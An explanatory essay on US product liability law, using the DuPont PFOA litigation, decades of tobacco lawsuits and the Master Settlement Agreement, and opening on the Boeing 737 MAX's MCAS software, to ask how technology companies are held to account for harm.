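# Holding technology companies to account for harm: past cases, why many failed, and what they mean for AI developers

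## What must be shown before a company pays for the harm it does?

Product liability law governs when companies must pay for injuries their products cause. In the United States it is mostly part of tort law, which lets victims of certain wrongs sue for money. State judges made most tort law case by case, and legislatures have since added to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists three purposes of tort law: compensating the injured, deterring harmful conduct and punishing it. Achieving one does not always achieve the others. A company can compensate its victims in full and still profit from the conduct that harmed them, or it can change a product under pressure without paying anyone.

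Liability, the legal duty to pay for or repair harm one has caused, depends on what the plaintiff (the person who sues) can prove. Suppose a manufacturer has sold ten million portable electric heaters that have no switch to cut the power when they fall over. One heater in 10,000 tips over and starts a fire that does $100,000 of damage, for a total of 1,000 fires and $100 million of harm. A tip-over switch would have cost $3 per heater, or $30 million in all, and would have prevented every fire.

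### Four things to prove

A family whose house has burned down can claim negligence, meaning that the maker failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken. The family has to prove four things. First, the maker owed them a duty of care, which is seldom in doubt when a company sells a physical product to the public. Second, the maker breached that duty, for example by skipping a tip-over test that its competitors ran. Third, the family suffered damage of a kind that courts recognise. Burns and a burnt house qualify, but courts are more reluctant to recognise purely financial losses, such as the lost takings of a shop that had to close while the firefighters worked. Fourth, the breach caused the damage.

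To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the fire would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them was direct enough that the maker could reasonably have foreseen such a result. For many products, claims fail on the first requirement. Suppose the house also had bad wiring that could have started the fire. Courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if it was more likely than not the cause (Shavell 2005, *Liability for Accidents*). If there is a 40% chance that the heater started the fire in every such house, the maker pays for none of the fires, though it caused two in five. A company that expects this would not reduce what it pays in court by making its heater safer. Some courts have instead made defendants pay in proportion to the probability that they caused the harm, sometimes estimated from market share, but that remains the exception. Proving causation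 also usually requires an expert witness, and since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, federal judges have screened experts' qualifications and methods before a jury hears them.

Under strict product liability, the family does not have to prove carelessness. They must show that a commercial seller sold the heater, that the heater was defective when sold, and that the defect caused their injury. One reason courts have given for the rule is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than a customer can. By the mid-1970s, most states had adopted some version of the rule, according to Justia's *The Expansion of Tort Liability in the United States*.

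Much then depends on what counts as "defective". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sorts defects into three kinds. A heater that leaves the factory with a loose wire, contrary to the maker's plans, has a manufacturing defect. The missing switch is a design defect, because it makes every unit dangerous in a way that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided. If the box does not tell buyers that a fallen heater can set fire to a carpet, the defect is a failure to warn.

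Strict liability is really strict only for manufacturing defects like the loose wire. Shavell (2002) points out in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* that American courts in effect apply a negligence rule to design and warnings, because the maker is liable only if a safer design or a warning was available at reasonable cost. Henderson and Twerski, who helped to write this requirement into the Restatement, defend it in *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design* as the majority position in American case law. Some courts have used a different test. In the version given in CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a law-school teaching text, the plaintiff shows that the product was more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. European law is closer to that second test. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, describe a defective product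 as one without the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The choice of test affects the family's costs, because they need an engineer to show a workable alternative. Warnings are difficult for a different reason, which is that a plaintiff can nearly always imagine a clearer label. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site for reviews of legal scholarship, wrote that the standard has "bedeviled courts and commentators alike".

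A family that could prove all this may still lose before trial if preemption or a statutory immunity applies. Under preemption, a federal law overrides state laws and state-law claims on the same matter. A statutory immunity bars certain claims against a whole class of companies, however strong the evidence.

### Who can sue, and for what

The family is only one of several possible opponents. Each has its own burden of proof and its own remedies.

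| Who brings the case | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|
| An injured person | The elements of negligence or of strict liability | Medical costs, lost income, property, pain and suffering; punitive damages for egregious conduct |
| A class: a few people suing for everyone in the same position | The same, plus enough in common for one case to decide all the claims | One judgment or settlement for the members to share |
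| A state attorney general, the state's chief legal officer | A breach of state law, often without proof of injury to each resident | Civil penalties, refunds for consumers, orders to change conduct |
| A regulator | A breach of the statute or rules it enforces | Fines, recalls, orders to change conduct |
| Shareholders | That the company misled investors, or that directors failed in their duties | Investors' losses, or money that directors pay back to the company |
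| A prosecutor | A crime, beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal fines; prison for individuals |

Private plaintiffs in federal court must also show a concrete injury to have standing. Someone who owns a heater prone to tipping over may struggle to show one if theirs never has. Class actions work best when every buyer lost the same small amount of money, and they work badly for injuries such as burns, which differ from person to person.

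An attorney general has fewer of these problems and can ask for more. A civil penalty is a sum paid to the state for breaking a law, often set per violation. If a state's consumer law allowed $5,000 for each deceptive sale and the maker had sold 200,000 heaters there, the maximum penalty would be $1 billion, ten times the harm from all the fires in the country. Actual penalties are usually far lower, but the maximum affects settlement negotiations. Attorneys general can also sue over a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health, and ask the court to make the company abate it, by cleaning it up or paying for the cleanup. Many such cases end in a consent judgment, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce, usually without any admission of wrongdoing. The states' 1998 settlement with the cigarette makers is the best-known example.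 Penalties go to the state and shareholders' damages go to investors, so a company can pay large sums without any of the money reaching the people whose houses burned.

### What a lawsuit brings out

Lawsuits produce information as well as money. In discovery, the stage of a US case when each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony, the family's lawyers can demand the heater company's test reports and internal emails. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) describes what discovery revealed about DuPont, which for six decades released PFOA, a toxic chemical used to make Teflon, around its plant in West Virginia. Neighbours and regulators knew almost nothing about it until a farming family, the Tennants, lost their cattle and sued. Company documents then showed that DuPont had known by the early 1960s that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits, and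 by 1984 that it was in local tap water.

When thousands of people sue over the same product, federal courts can put their cases before one judge for the stages before trial. The judge may hold bellwether trials, which are test cases that help both sides estimate what the rest are worth. Residents near the DuPont plant had brought a class action over their drinking water. In the settlement, the company agreed to an independent science panel, which in 2012 linked PFOA to six diseases. Some 3,500 people in the area had one of these diseases, and each was free to claim damages. The first few trials, in 2015 and 2016, ended in awards between $1.6 million and $12.5 million. In February 2017 DuPont settled all the cases for $670.7 million, an average of about $190,000 per person, which was far less than the smallest trial award.

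### When a precaution pays

The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough came from Learned Hand, a federal appeals judge in New York. In January 1944 a barge full of flour broke loose in New York harbour, struck a tanker's propeller and sank. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have saved it, but the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody else was aboard to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, Hand (1947) reasoned that the owner's duty depended on the probability of an accident (P), the size of the loss (L) and the burden of the precaution (B). An owner who skips the precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand had no figures for any of the three, but he pointed to the crowded wartime harbour and the short January days, and held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours.

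For the heater, the probability of harm (P) is one in 10,000 and the loss if it happens (L) is $100,000, so the expected loss is $10 per heater. Adding the switch would cost $3 (B), so leaving it out is negligent.

As Shavell argues, buyers often cannot tell a safer product from a riskier one, and when they can't, a firm that spends money on safety cannot charge for it. If buyers knew the risk, they would pay $3 to avoid an expected loss of $10, and the market could reward safety without any courts. Liability is meant to supply the missing incentive. If the maker had to pay for every fire, it would face the whole $100 million and would fit the switch out of self-interest.

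In practice a company weighs the cost of a precaution against the liability it expects, which may be much less than the harm. Let q be the chance of being held liable, D the damages, r the yearly return the company can earn on its money, and t the years until it pays. The precaution is worth its cost to the company if

B < q × D ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose only one victim in five wins, because the others do not suspect the heater, cannot afford a lawyer or cannot prove causation. The maker then expects to pay $20 million. The switch costs $30 million, so the maker leaves it out, even though it would prevent $100 million of harm.

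Raising the damages can correct this. Shavell shows that if a court makes an injurer pay only with probability q, damages of 1/q times the harm make the expected payment equal the harm. For the heater, damages would be five times the harm, or $500 million, and a one-in-five chance of paying that gives an expected payment of $100 million. Any multiple above one and a half would be enough to get this switch fitted, but it takes a multiple of five to make the company weigh every possible precaution as if the whole loss were its own.

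Delay does similar damage. If the fires happen this year, the payment comes 20 years later, and the company earns 10% a year in the meantime, it can meet a bill of $100 million by setting aside about $15 million today. Even if liability is certain, that costs half as much as the switch.

| Chance of liability | Damages | Paid | Expected cost in today's money | Does the $30 million switch pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
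| Certain | $100 million | At once | $100 million | Yes |
| One in five | $100 million | At once | $20 million | No |
| One in five | $500 million | At once | $100 million | Yes |
| Certain | $100 million | After 20 years | $15 million | No |
| One in five | $500 million | After 20 years | $15 million | No |

In the last row, fivefold damages make up for the victims who never win, but not for the delay before the company pays. Making up for the delay would also require interest from the date of the harm, at roughly the rate the company earns on its money.

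DuPont's executives faced this kind of choice in May 1984, when they met to discuss PFOA, the chemical in the tap water. They could stop using it, keep using it and invest in controlling the pollution, or carry on as before. They chose the last option and more than doubled production. Shapira and Zingales calculate that a $1 billion sanction in 2017 was equivalent to only $100 million in 1984, and that polluting may have been the profitable choice if the executives put the chance of being caught and punished below 19%. Nobody knows what odds they had in mind. The documents do not show a conscious decision to harm anyone, and the memo of the meeting recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard. But insiders called PFOA the company's "number one legal issue", so they knew of the legal risk, and it took several unlikely events to hold the company to account.

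Punitive damages are money a defendant pays on top of compensation. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award them if, and only if, the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American courts instead consider how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court also told judges to consider the disparity between the harm and the punitive award. That is hard to reconcile with Polinsky and Shavell's economic theory, under which the harms least likely to be detected call for the largest awards relative to the harm. They add that punitive damages may fail to punish the culpable employees, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead.

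Liability can also make companies too careful. In one of Shavell's examples, the right amount of care costs 3 and a higher level costs 5. If courts sometimes misjudge how careful the company was, its total expected cost is 6.3 with the right amount of care and 5.45 with the higher level, so it overspends on care. The same uncertainty can discourage research, because a company that investigates a safer design creates evidence that a court could use to show it had the chance to adopt one. Multiplying damages adds no deterrence if a company could not pay even the basic sum.

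### Five results

The money a company pays is a poor measure of what a case achieved, so it helps to look at five results separately. Compensation is what the injured people received, compared with what they lost and how long they waited. Disclosure is whether the public learned what the company knew and when it knew it. Product change means that the harmful product became safer or left the market. Consequences for individuals are the jobs, money or liberty that the decision-makers lost. New law is any statute or precedent that binds later companies as well as this one.

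DuPont's record is uneven on this scale. The sick received $670.7 million, 33 years after the meeting. Discovery led to extensive disclosure. DuPont stopped using PFOA by 2013 but replaced it with a chemical from the same family, whose long-term effects on health are still uncertain. Shapira and Zingales found that by the time the story came out, the executives of the 1980s had died, retired or come through unscathed, without being mentioned in the press coverage of PFOA. In 2026 the two were still proposing changes to the law, including better rules on interest for the years before judgment and a right for private citizens to sue polluters on the government's behalf.

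## How did cigarette makers avoid paying for forty years, and what ended that?

American cigarette makers put off paying for longer than DuPont did. Smokers and their families began to sue in 1954 and had brought more than 800 claims by 1994. Two of those claims won verdicts, but appeals courts reversed both. In 2001, Grady Carter of Florida became the first smoker to collect a jury award.

For most of that time the companies relied on the same defences. They argued that nobody had proved smoking caused the plaintiff's cancer. If a jury was unlikely to believe that, they argued that the smoker had known the risk and smoked anyway. They also made each case so expensive that few plaintiffs' lawyers could afford to reach a jury.

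### Keeping the question open

By 1953 several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer. That December the heads of the largest cigarette companies met in New York with John W. Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. In January 1954 they placed a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they said there was no proof that cigarettes caused lung cancer, promised to cooperate with public health officials, and announced that they would fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

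Hill had persuaded the chief executives that funding science would serve them better than shunning it, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. Their money helped scientists who doubted the link keep a controversy going. The industry later used the same method on second-hand smoke. In 1998 Barnes and Bero examined 106 review articles on whether second-hand smoke is harmful. Thirty-nine concluded that it was not, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry had written 29 of those. Such ties were the only factor that predicted the conclusion, after allowing for article quality, peer review, topic and year. That doesn't prove that money changed anyone's mind, since the industry could also seek out scientists who already agreed with it, but either would help a company facing lawsuits.

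Doubt makes it harder for a plaintiff to prove causation and to show that the maker could have foreseen the harm. In 1960 a jury in Miami found that Lucky Strike cigarettes had killed a smoker named Edwin Green, but also that the American Tobacco Company could not have known of the danger in time to warn him. His family got nothing, even after a second trial and nine more years of litigation. In 1965 the American Law Institute added another obstacle. It took the view, in the second edition of its Restatement, that ordinary tobacco is not defective just because smoking can injure people. Under that view, a plaintiff would have to show that something was wrong with the particular cigarettes.

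### The smoker's own choice

In 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report on the hazards of smoking. Congress then required a warning on every cigarette packet from 1 January 1966. The companies went on disputing the science, but their lawyers could now also argue that the smoker had read the warning and accepted the danger. This argument, called assumption of risk, can defeat a claim even when the maker knew its product was deadly.

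The companies' claim that nobody knew whether cigarettes caused cancer was hard to reconcile with their claim that customers knew the risk. But a defendant may make inconsistent arguments, and a company could win if the jury accepted either one. The U.S. Surgeon General's 2000 report, *Reducing Tobacco Use*, attributes many of the industry's victories before 1994 to the free-choice defences.

### Making the other side spend

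In 1983 three New Jersey law firms agreed to bring cases for smokers with lung cancer, and they eventually filed eight. They worked on contingency, paying all the expenses themselves and recovering them only if they won. Ten years later one of the firms, Budd Larner, asked a judge to release it from the last of these cases because it could no longer afford to continue. According to *Haines v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1993), the firms had spent about $1.2 million in cash and more than $5 million worth of lawyers' and paralegals' time.

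The client opposed the request and pointed the judge to a memo that J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, had written in April 1988 after plaintiffs dropped nine cases in California. Jordan explained that aggressive depositions and discovery had made the cases ruinously expensive for the other side, especially for lawyers who worked alone. Paraphrasing General Patton, he said the company had won "by making that other son of a bitch spend all of his" money. The judge said this attitude was intolerable if the defendants really held it, and refused to let the firm leave the case.

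A lawyer deciding whether to take a case compares its cost with the expected award, which is the likely award multiplied by the chance of winning. The industry could raise the cost and lower the expected award, and because it refused to settle with individual smokers, no plaintiff's lawyer could hope to recover the costs early. The strategy also worked outside personal injury law. In 1994 Philip Morris sued the television network ABC for $10 billion over a report that cigarette companies "spiked" their products with nicotine. ABC's lawyers thought the network had a 65% chance of winning, but it apologised and reportedly paid about $15 million towards Philip Morris's legal costs.

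British smokers did no better. The Independent reported in 1999 that most of the lung cancer sufferers suing in the High Court had decided to drop their claims, which effectively ended tobacco litigation in the United Kingdom.

### Rose Cipollone's case

Rose Cipollone's case is the best known of the eight in New Jersey. She started smoking Chesterfields in 1942, when she was about 17, and smoked one to two packs a day for four decades. In 1952 Liggett, which made Chesterfields, advertised that a medical specialist had found no harm to smokers' noses, throats and "accessory organs". She switched in 1955 to Liggett's new filter brand, which it promoted as "just what the doctor ordered", and after 1968 to brands made by Philip Morris and Lorillard. Doctors found that she had lung cancer in 1981. She kept smoking until they removed a lung, and afterwards smoked in secret. She and her husband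 Antonio sued all three companies in August 1983, and she died the following year.

The evidence about what she knew was mixed. Her husband had shown her news reports about cancer for years, and she had prayed to Saint Jude to protect her from it. But she had also read the industry's statements that the link was unproven, and testified that she believed tobacco companies "wouldn't do anything that was really going to kill you".

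Her lawyers obtained many internal documents. In April 1988, Judge H. Lee Sarokin ruled that a jury could conclude that the companies had conspired to hide the dangers of smoking, in a scheme "devious in its purpose and devastating in its results" (Los Angeles Times, *Judge Allows Tobacco Firms' Trial to Continue*). The jury rejected that claim. On 13 June 1988, it found Liggett liable for breaking an express warranty, a seller's promise about its product, and awarded her husband $400,000 (Darnell and Nadler, *Important Rulings Emanating from the Cipollone Tobacco Trial*). It also found that Liggett had failed to warn smokers adequately before 1966, but held Rose Cipollone 80% responsible. Under New Jersey law, a plaintiff who bears more than half the fault recovers nothing, so her estate got nothing.

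In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (1990), the Third Circuit set the award aside. The judges held that Liggett should have had the chance to prove that Rose Cipollone disbelieved its advertisements, because if she did, they were not part of what she was paying for. But the judges also found that the trial had been unfair to her. An earlier ruling on the warning-label law had prevented the jury from considering how the companies advertised after 1965, yet the jury had counted her own smoking after 1965 as her fault. Her husband was entitled to a new trial on the failure to warn. He died shortly after the ruling, and their son took over the case.

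That earlier ruling raised the question of preemption that went to the Supreme Court. Preemption is express when Congress writes into a statute that it overrides state law, and implied when a state rule would conflict with Congress's aims. In 1986 the Third Circuit had found implied preemption, reasoning that Congress had balanced warning the public against protecting the economy, and that state juries would upset that balance by demanding stronger warnings. Time's *Butting Out a Lawsuit* noted then that the decision might affect almost 100 other pending suits.

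The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992) depended instead on the wording of two statutes. The 1965 law barred states from requiring additional "statements" about health on packets or in advertising. The justices read that as a limit only on legislatures and regulators, so it did not block claims for damages. The 1969 law was broader and barred states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising of properly labelled cigarettes. Four justices, led by John Paul Stevens, reasoned that a damages award enforces a legal duty and can therefore be a "requirement". They examined the duty behind each claim separately.

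| What the plaintiff alleges | Result in 1992 |
|---|---|
| The company gave too little warning before the 1969 law | Can proceed |
| Its later advertising should have carried more or clearer warnings | Preempted |
| Its later advertising played down the danger and so cancelled out the official warning | Preempted |
| It broke a promise made in its advertising | Can proceed |
| It lied about important facts | Can proceed |
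| It hid facts that state law required it to disclose by some route other than advertising | Can proceed |
| It conspired with other companies to deceive the public | Can proceed |

Three other justices would have let every claim proceed, and two would have blocked them all. The claims that Stevens's group allowed therefore survived by seven votes to two, and those it rejected failed by six to three. In 2008 a majority of the Court adopted his approach and let smokers sue over the marketing of "light" cigarettes.

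The warning that Congress had required on cigarettes to protect smokers therefore blocked the simplest claim against the companies. Smokers could still sue over lies and broken promises, but those claims were harder to prove. They depended on what executives knew and said, so plaintiffs needed the companies' files.

The Cipollone family had won most of the argument but still faced a second trial, this time without Judge Sarokin. The appeal court had removed him from another tobacco case because of what he had written there about the industry's concealment of evidence. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 1992), he stepped down from this case too, insisting that his rulings had rested on ten years of evidence. The family dropped the suit on 5 November 1992. An encyclopedia account, *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, attributes the decision to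 nine years of expense and the prospect of starting again. Budd Larner estimated that the last stage before trial, the trial itself and the appeals had cost some $3.5 million in cash and staff time, nearly nine times the award that the appeal court had overturned.

### Insiders and documents

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks, newspapers and members of Congress had internal documents from one of the companies, Brown & Williamson. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, had secretly copied about 4,000 pages. In a document from 1963, its top lawyer had written that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". Brown & Williamson took legal action to get the papers back, but too many people already had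 copies.

Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, testified in a Mississippi lawsuit in November 1995, although he had agreed to keep the company's secrets. He said its executives had known nicotine was addictive. CBS had recorded an interview with him that year but, fearing a lawsuit, did not broadcast it in full until February 1996.

Then Liggett, the smallest of the major manufacturers, broke with the rest of the industry. It was short of money, and its owner, Bennett LeBow, was trying to take over RJR Nabisco. Limiting what Liggett might owe would make it easier to merge or sell, so in March 1996 LeBow settled with five states. The takeover attempt failed. In March 1997 he settled with 22 states, publicly accepted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and agreed to hand over documents about the industry's joint dealings. His rivals could no longer present a common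 front.

The largest release of internal records came from Minnesota, whose attorney general had sued in 1994 and concentrated on discovery. The companies had long sent sensitive research through lawyers so that they could claim legal privilege, the rule that keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential. Tobacco Control Laws' *Haines v. Liggett Group Inc., et al* describes how they had used the same argument in New Jersey to withhold the papers of the industry's research body. Privilege does not protect communications that further a fraud, and in 1998 the Minnesota courts ordered the release of tens of thousands of such documents. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the case made millions of pages public. Lawyers in later cases could use them without repeating years of discovery, which removed much of the industry's financial advantage.

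Federal prosecutors investigated the executives who had testified in 1994 and presented evidence to two grand juries, but ended the investigation in 1999 without charging any of them.

### Suing for the state's money

Plaintiffs' lawyers also found ways to make one case large enough to justify its cost. In 1994 more than 60 law firms each pledged $100,000 a year to *Castano*, a class action for all the addicted smokers in the country. An appeal court broke up the class in 1996 because the laws of the 50 states differed too much. Lawyers then filed statewide class actions, but most of those failed too.

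The approach that worked was to sue for states' losses instead of smokers'. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, was paying to treat smokers' illnesses, and states bear part of its cost. On 23 May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general, Mike Moore, sued to recover that money. An insurer that pays a customer's bills normally sues in the customer's place and faces every defence that would have worked against the customer. Moore avoided those defences by claiming for the state's own loss, arguing that the companies had enriched themselves by leaving taxpayers with their costs. As the U.S. Surgeon General put it, the industry could not plausibly argue that a state had chosen to smoke. In February 1995 the judge refused to dismiss the case and struck out the defences based on smokers' free choice.

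Moore's theory also made causation easier to prove, because Mississippi did not need to show which patients' cancers came from cigarettes. The state planned to estimate statistically how much of its Medicaid spending smoking had caused, and to divide that amount among the companies by market share. The companies could reply that smokers who die early save the state money on pensions and care, but that argument would be awkward to make in court.

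Minnesota relied instead on its consumer protection and antitrust laws. It also sued over the companies' 1954 promises, arguing that they had taken on a duty to do honest research and tell the public the results. By 1997 about 41 states had sued. Many hired private lawyers on contingency, so taxpayers carried little of the risk.

Four states settled before the rest. In July 1997, Mississippi accepted at least $3.3 billion, to be paid over 25 years, and Florida and Texas followed. Minnesota settled for about $6.1 billion in May 1998, during closing arguments in a three-month trial. Together the four states were due more than $35 billion. Mississippi had also secured the right to any better terms another state obtained, so each later deal improved Mississippi's.

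### The Master Settlement Agreement

In June 1997 the companies and a group of attorneys general announced a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. The companies would have accepted federal regulation of tobacco in exchange for an end to class actions and to punitive damages in smokers' suits, which only Congress could grant. Senator John McCain turned the plan into a much tougher bill. According to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*, the bill would have set aside $2.5 billion a year for tobacco control and charged the companies up to $2 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall by 30% in five years and 60% in ten. The bill failed in the Senate in 1998.

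The attorneys general went back to the companies and signed the Master Settlement Agreement on 23 November 1998. It covers 46 states and the four largest manufacturers, which sold about 97% of American cigarettes. The states were to receive at least $206 billion over the first 25 years, mostly in annual payments that continue for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. The companies gave up billboards, advertising on public transport, most event sponsorship, and any marketing aimed at young people. They dissolved their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute, and the research body they had founded in 1954. They also had to put the documents from the state cases in a public archive and pay for a foundation to discourage youth smoking. The states dropped their claims, but individual smokers kept the right to sue. The agreement did not include federal regulation, a penalty for missing a youth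 smoking target, or rules about how states should spend the money.

The payments rise and fall with the number of cigarettes sold, so the agreement works much like a tax and gives the states a financial interest in the companies' sales. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion over its marketing of "light" cigarettes and required it to post a $12 billion bond to appeal. When the company warned that it might miss its next payment to the states, dozens of attorneys general asked the court to reduce the bond. The judge reduced it, and the Illinois Supreme Court later overturned the award.

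A second feature protects the companies from competition. Manufacturers outside the agreement could have undercut them, so the states passed laws requiring outsiders to pay roughly the same amount per cigarette into a reserve for future claims.

### A racketeering judgment without damages

The federal government sued in 1999 to recover what it had spent on smokers' medical care. A judge dismissed that part of the case in 2000. The remaining claim was under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, or RICO, a law Congress wrote with organised crime in mind. The government said the companies had run a fraud for half a century and asked for about $280 billion of past profits.

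In 2005 an appeal court ruled that the government could not take the companies' past profits. The civil part of RICO lets judges "prevent and restrain" future violations, and the court reasoned that taking away past profits does neither. It based this on the statute as Congress had written it. An economist would object that a company has less reason to avoid another fraud if it expects to keep the profits.

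In August 2006, after a trial, Judge Gladys Kessler issued a 1,683-page opinion finding that the companies had lied about disease, addiction, nicotine levels, "light" cigarettes and marketing to children, and had suppressed and destroyed evidence. The 2005 ruling prevented her from making them pay even for programmes to help smokers quit. She banned terms such as "light" and "low tar", extended the companies' duty to publish documents, and ordered them to run corrective statements about what they had concealed.

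The companies contested the wording of the statements for eleven years, partly on free speech grounds. The statements first appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, and signs in about 200,000 shops followed from 2023. Research published in 2026 found that about 80% of the shops examined displayed the signs properly. In 2024, 37% of American adults said they had seen the signs, and about half of that group trusted them.

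### What juries did once they had the files

Most of the later verdicts for individuals came from Florida. In *Engle*, a class action filed in 1994 for Floridians with smoking-related diseases, the lawyer Stanley Rosenblatt argued that the companies had deceived smokers. FindLaw called this shrewd, because a claim of intentional wrongdoing let him question the companies about their motives. Fraud also weakens the free-choice defence, since a deceived smoker did not knowingly accept the risk. The jury found for the class in 1999 and awarded $145 billion in punitive damages the next year.

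In 2006 the Florida Supreme Court cancelled the punitive award and dissolved the class, but it kept the jury's main findings. Former members could sue separately without having to prove again that cigarettes are addictive and cause particular diseases, or that the companies had been negligent and had conspired to hide information. Each still had to show that addiction to cigarettes had made them ill. About 8,000 sued. By the end of 2013 juries had decided 105 of these cases, according to the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services, and plaintiffs had won 71. At that pace of 21 trials a year, trying all the cases would have taken nearly four centuries. A separate trust fund, which three companies had agreed to during the appeal, paid $13,016 each to 42,553 people.

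Elsewhere, juries awarded enormous sums that judges then reduced. The U.S. Department of Health and Human Services' *Tobacco Litigation Case Summaries* lists 13 punitive damages awards made between 1999 and 2010. Two remained at their full amount, and five ended at zero.

| Case | Jury's punitive award | After appeals or retrial |
|---|---|---|
| *Williams*, Oregon, 1999 | $79.5 million | $79.5 million |
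| *Henley*, California, 1999 | $50 million | $9 million |
| *Engle*, Florida, 2000 | $145 billion | Nothing |
| *Boeken*, California, 2001 | $3 billion | $50 million |
| *Bullock*, California, 2002 | $28 billion | $13.8 million |
| *Evans*, Massachusetts, 2010 | $81 million | Nothing |

According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the *Bullock* jury calculated that one in 28,000 Californians with a smoking-related disease ever sues, and multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 to reach $28 billion. That is close to Shavell's rule that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. Applying the rule in 2002 was flawed because the companies were by then also paying the states, and because a second jury using the same multiplier would have charged them twice for the same victims. The courts objected instead to the disparity between punishment and harm, as the Supreme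 Court had in *BMW v. Gore*. The final punitive award was about 16 times Bullock's compensation.

### Prices, smoking and profits

On the day of the Master Settlement Agreement, the leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack, about a fifth of the average retail price. A rough guide to what the agreement cost them is the rate that states set for manufacturers outside it, which was about 19 cents a pack for 1999 and 38 cents from 2007, before adjusting for inflation. The difference between the price rise and these rates was not all profit, because the companies also had to cover up-front payments and the four earlier settlements. But smokers paid most of the bill through higher prices, leaving little for shareholders to pay.

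The higher price probably did more for public health than any other part of the agreement. Economists usually estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%, so a 20% increase should have cut it by around 8%. The benefit of the marketing limits is less clear. The industry's spending on advertising and promotion rose from $6.7 billion in 1998 to $15.2 billion in 2003, and most of it went on discounts that offset part of the price rise.

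Smoking did fall substantially after the settlement. The share of high-school students who had smoked in the past month rose from 27.5% in 1991 to 36.4% in 1997, then fell to 21.9% by 2003 and 3.8% by 2021. Among adults, the smoking rate fell from 24% in 1998 to about 11% in 2023. It is uncertain how much of this decline the settlement caused. Every state had a settlement by the end of 1998, so researchers have no state without one for comparison. States were also raising tobacco taxes and banning smoking in workplaces and bars, and in 2009 Congress raised the federal tax from 39 cents to $1.01 a pack. In the 2010s, many teenagers took up e-cigarettes instead.

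The settlement paid for a foundation that ran a national campaign, called "truth", which told teenagers how the industry had misled them. Farrelly and colleagues (2005) compared areas that saw many of its advertisements with areas that saw far fewer, and estimated that the campaign caused about 22% of the fall in youth smoking between 1999 and 2002. The tobacco company Lorillard spent five years in court trying to stop the campaign, arguing that the settlement forbade "vilification", and lost in 2006.

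Few states followed the foundation's example. Between 2000 and 2005, the states spent about 3.5% of their settlement money on tobacco control and used more than a fifth to cover budget shortfalls. In recent years they have collected over $20 billion annually from settlements and tobacco taxes combined and spent about 3% of it on prevention. In 2009 Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate tobacco, using language from McCain's failed bill.

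The companies have remained very profitable. They sell less than half as many cigarettes in the United States as they did in 1998, but they have raised prices enough to make up for it. Altria, the parent of Philip Morris USA, made nearly $11 billion in operating profit from cigarettes and cigars in 2024. The 25 years covered by the $206 billion figure have passed, and the payments continue.

None of the states' money was set aside for people made ill by smoking, but a later settlement in Canada did include money for them. Two class actions went to trial in Quebec in 2012, and the smokers won in 2015. The three companies they had sued later sought protection from their creditors, and in March 2025 an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion. Most of it goes to the provinces, but more than C$4 billion is for Quebec's smokers and their heirs.

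## Who answered when software led to deaths or wrongful convictions?

Cigarette companies could blame the smoker, and when software causes harm there is usually a user to blame, such as a pilot, driver or clerk. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over the system, and that this protects the technology and its maker. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Four cases from the past 25 years allow a rough test of her argument.

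### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old aeroplane, with larger engines mounted further forward. In some steep manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, which moved the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that one failed, MCAS would push the nose down when nothing was wrong. The pilots could correct this with a switch, but after five seconds MCAS would start again.

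A false sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and killed 189 people. The same thing happened on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

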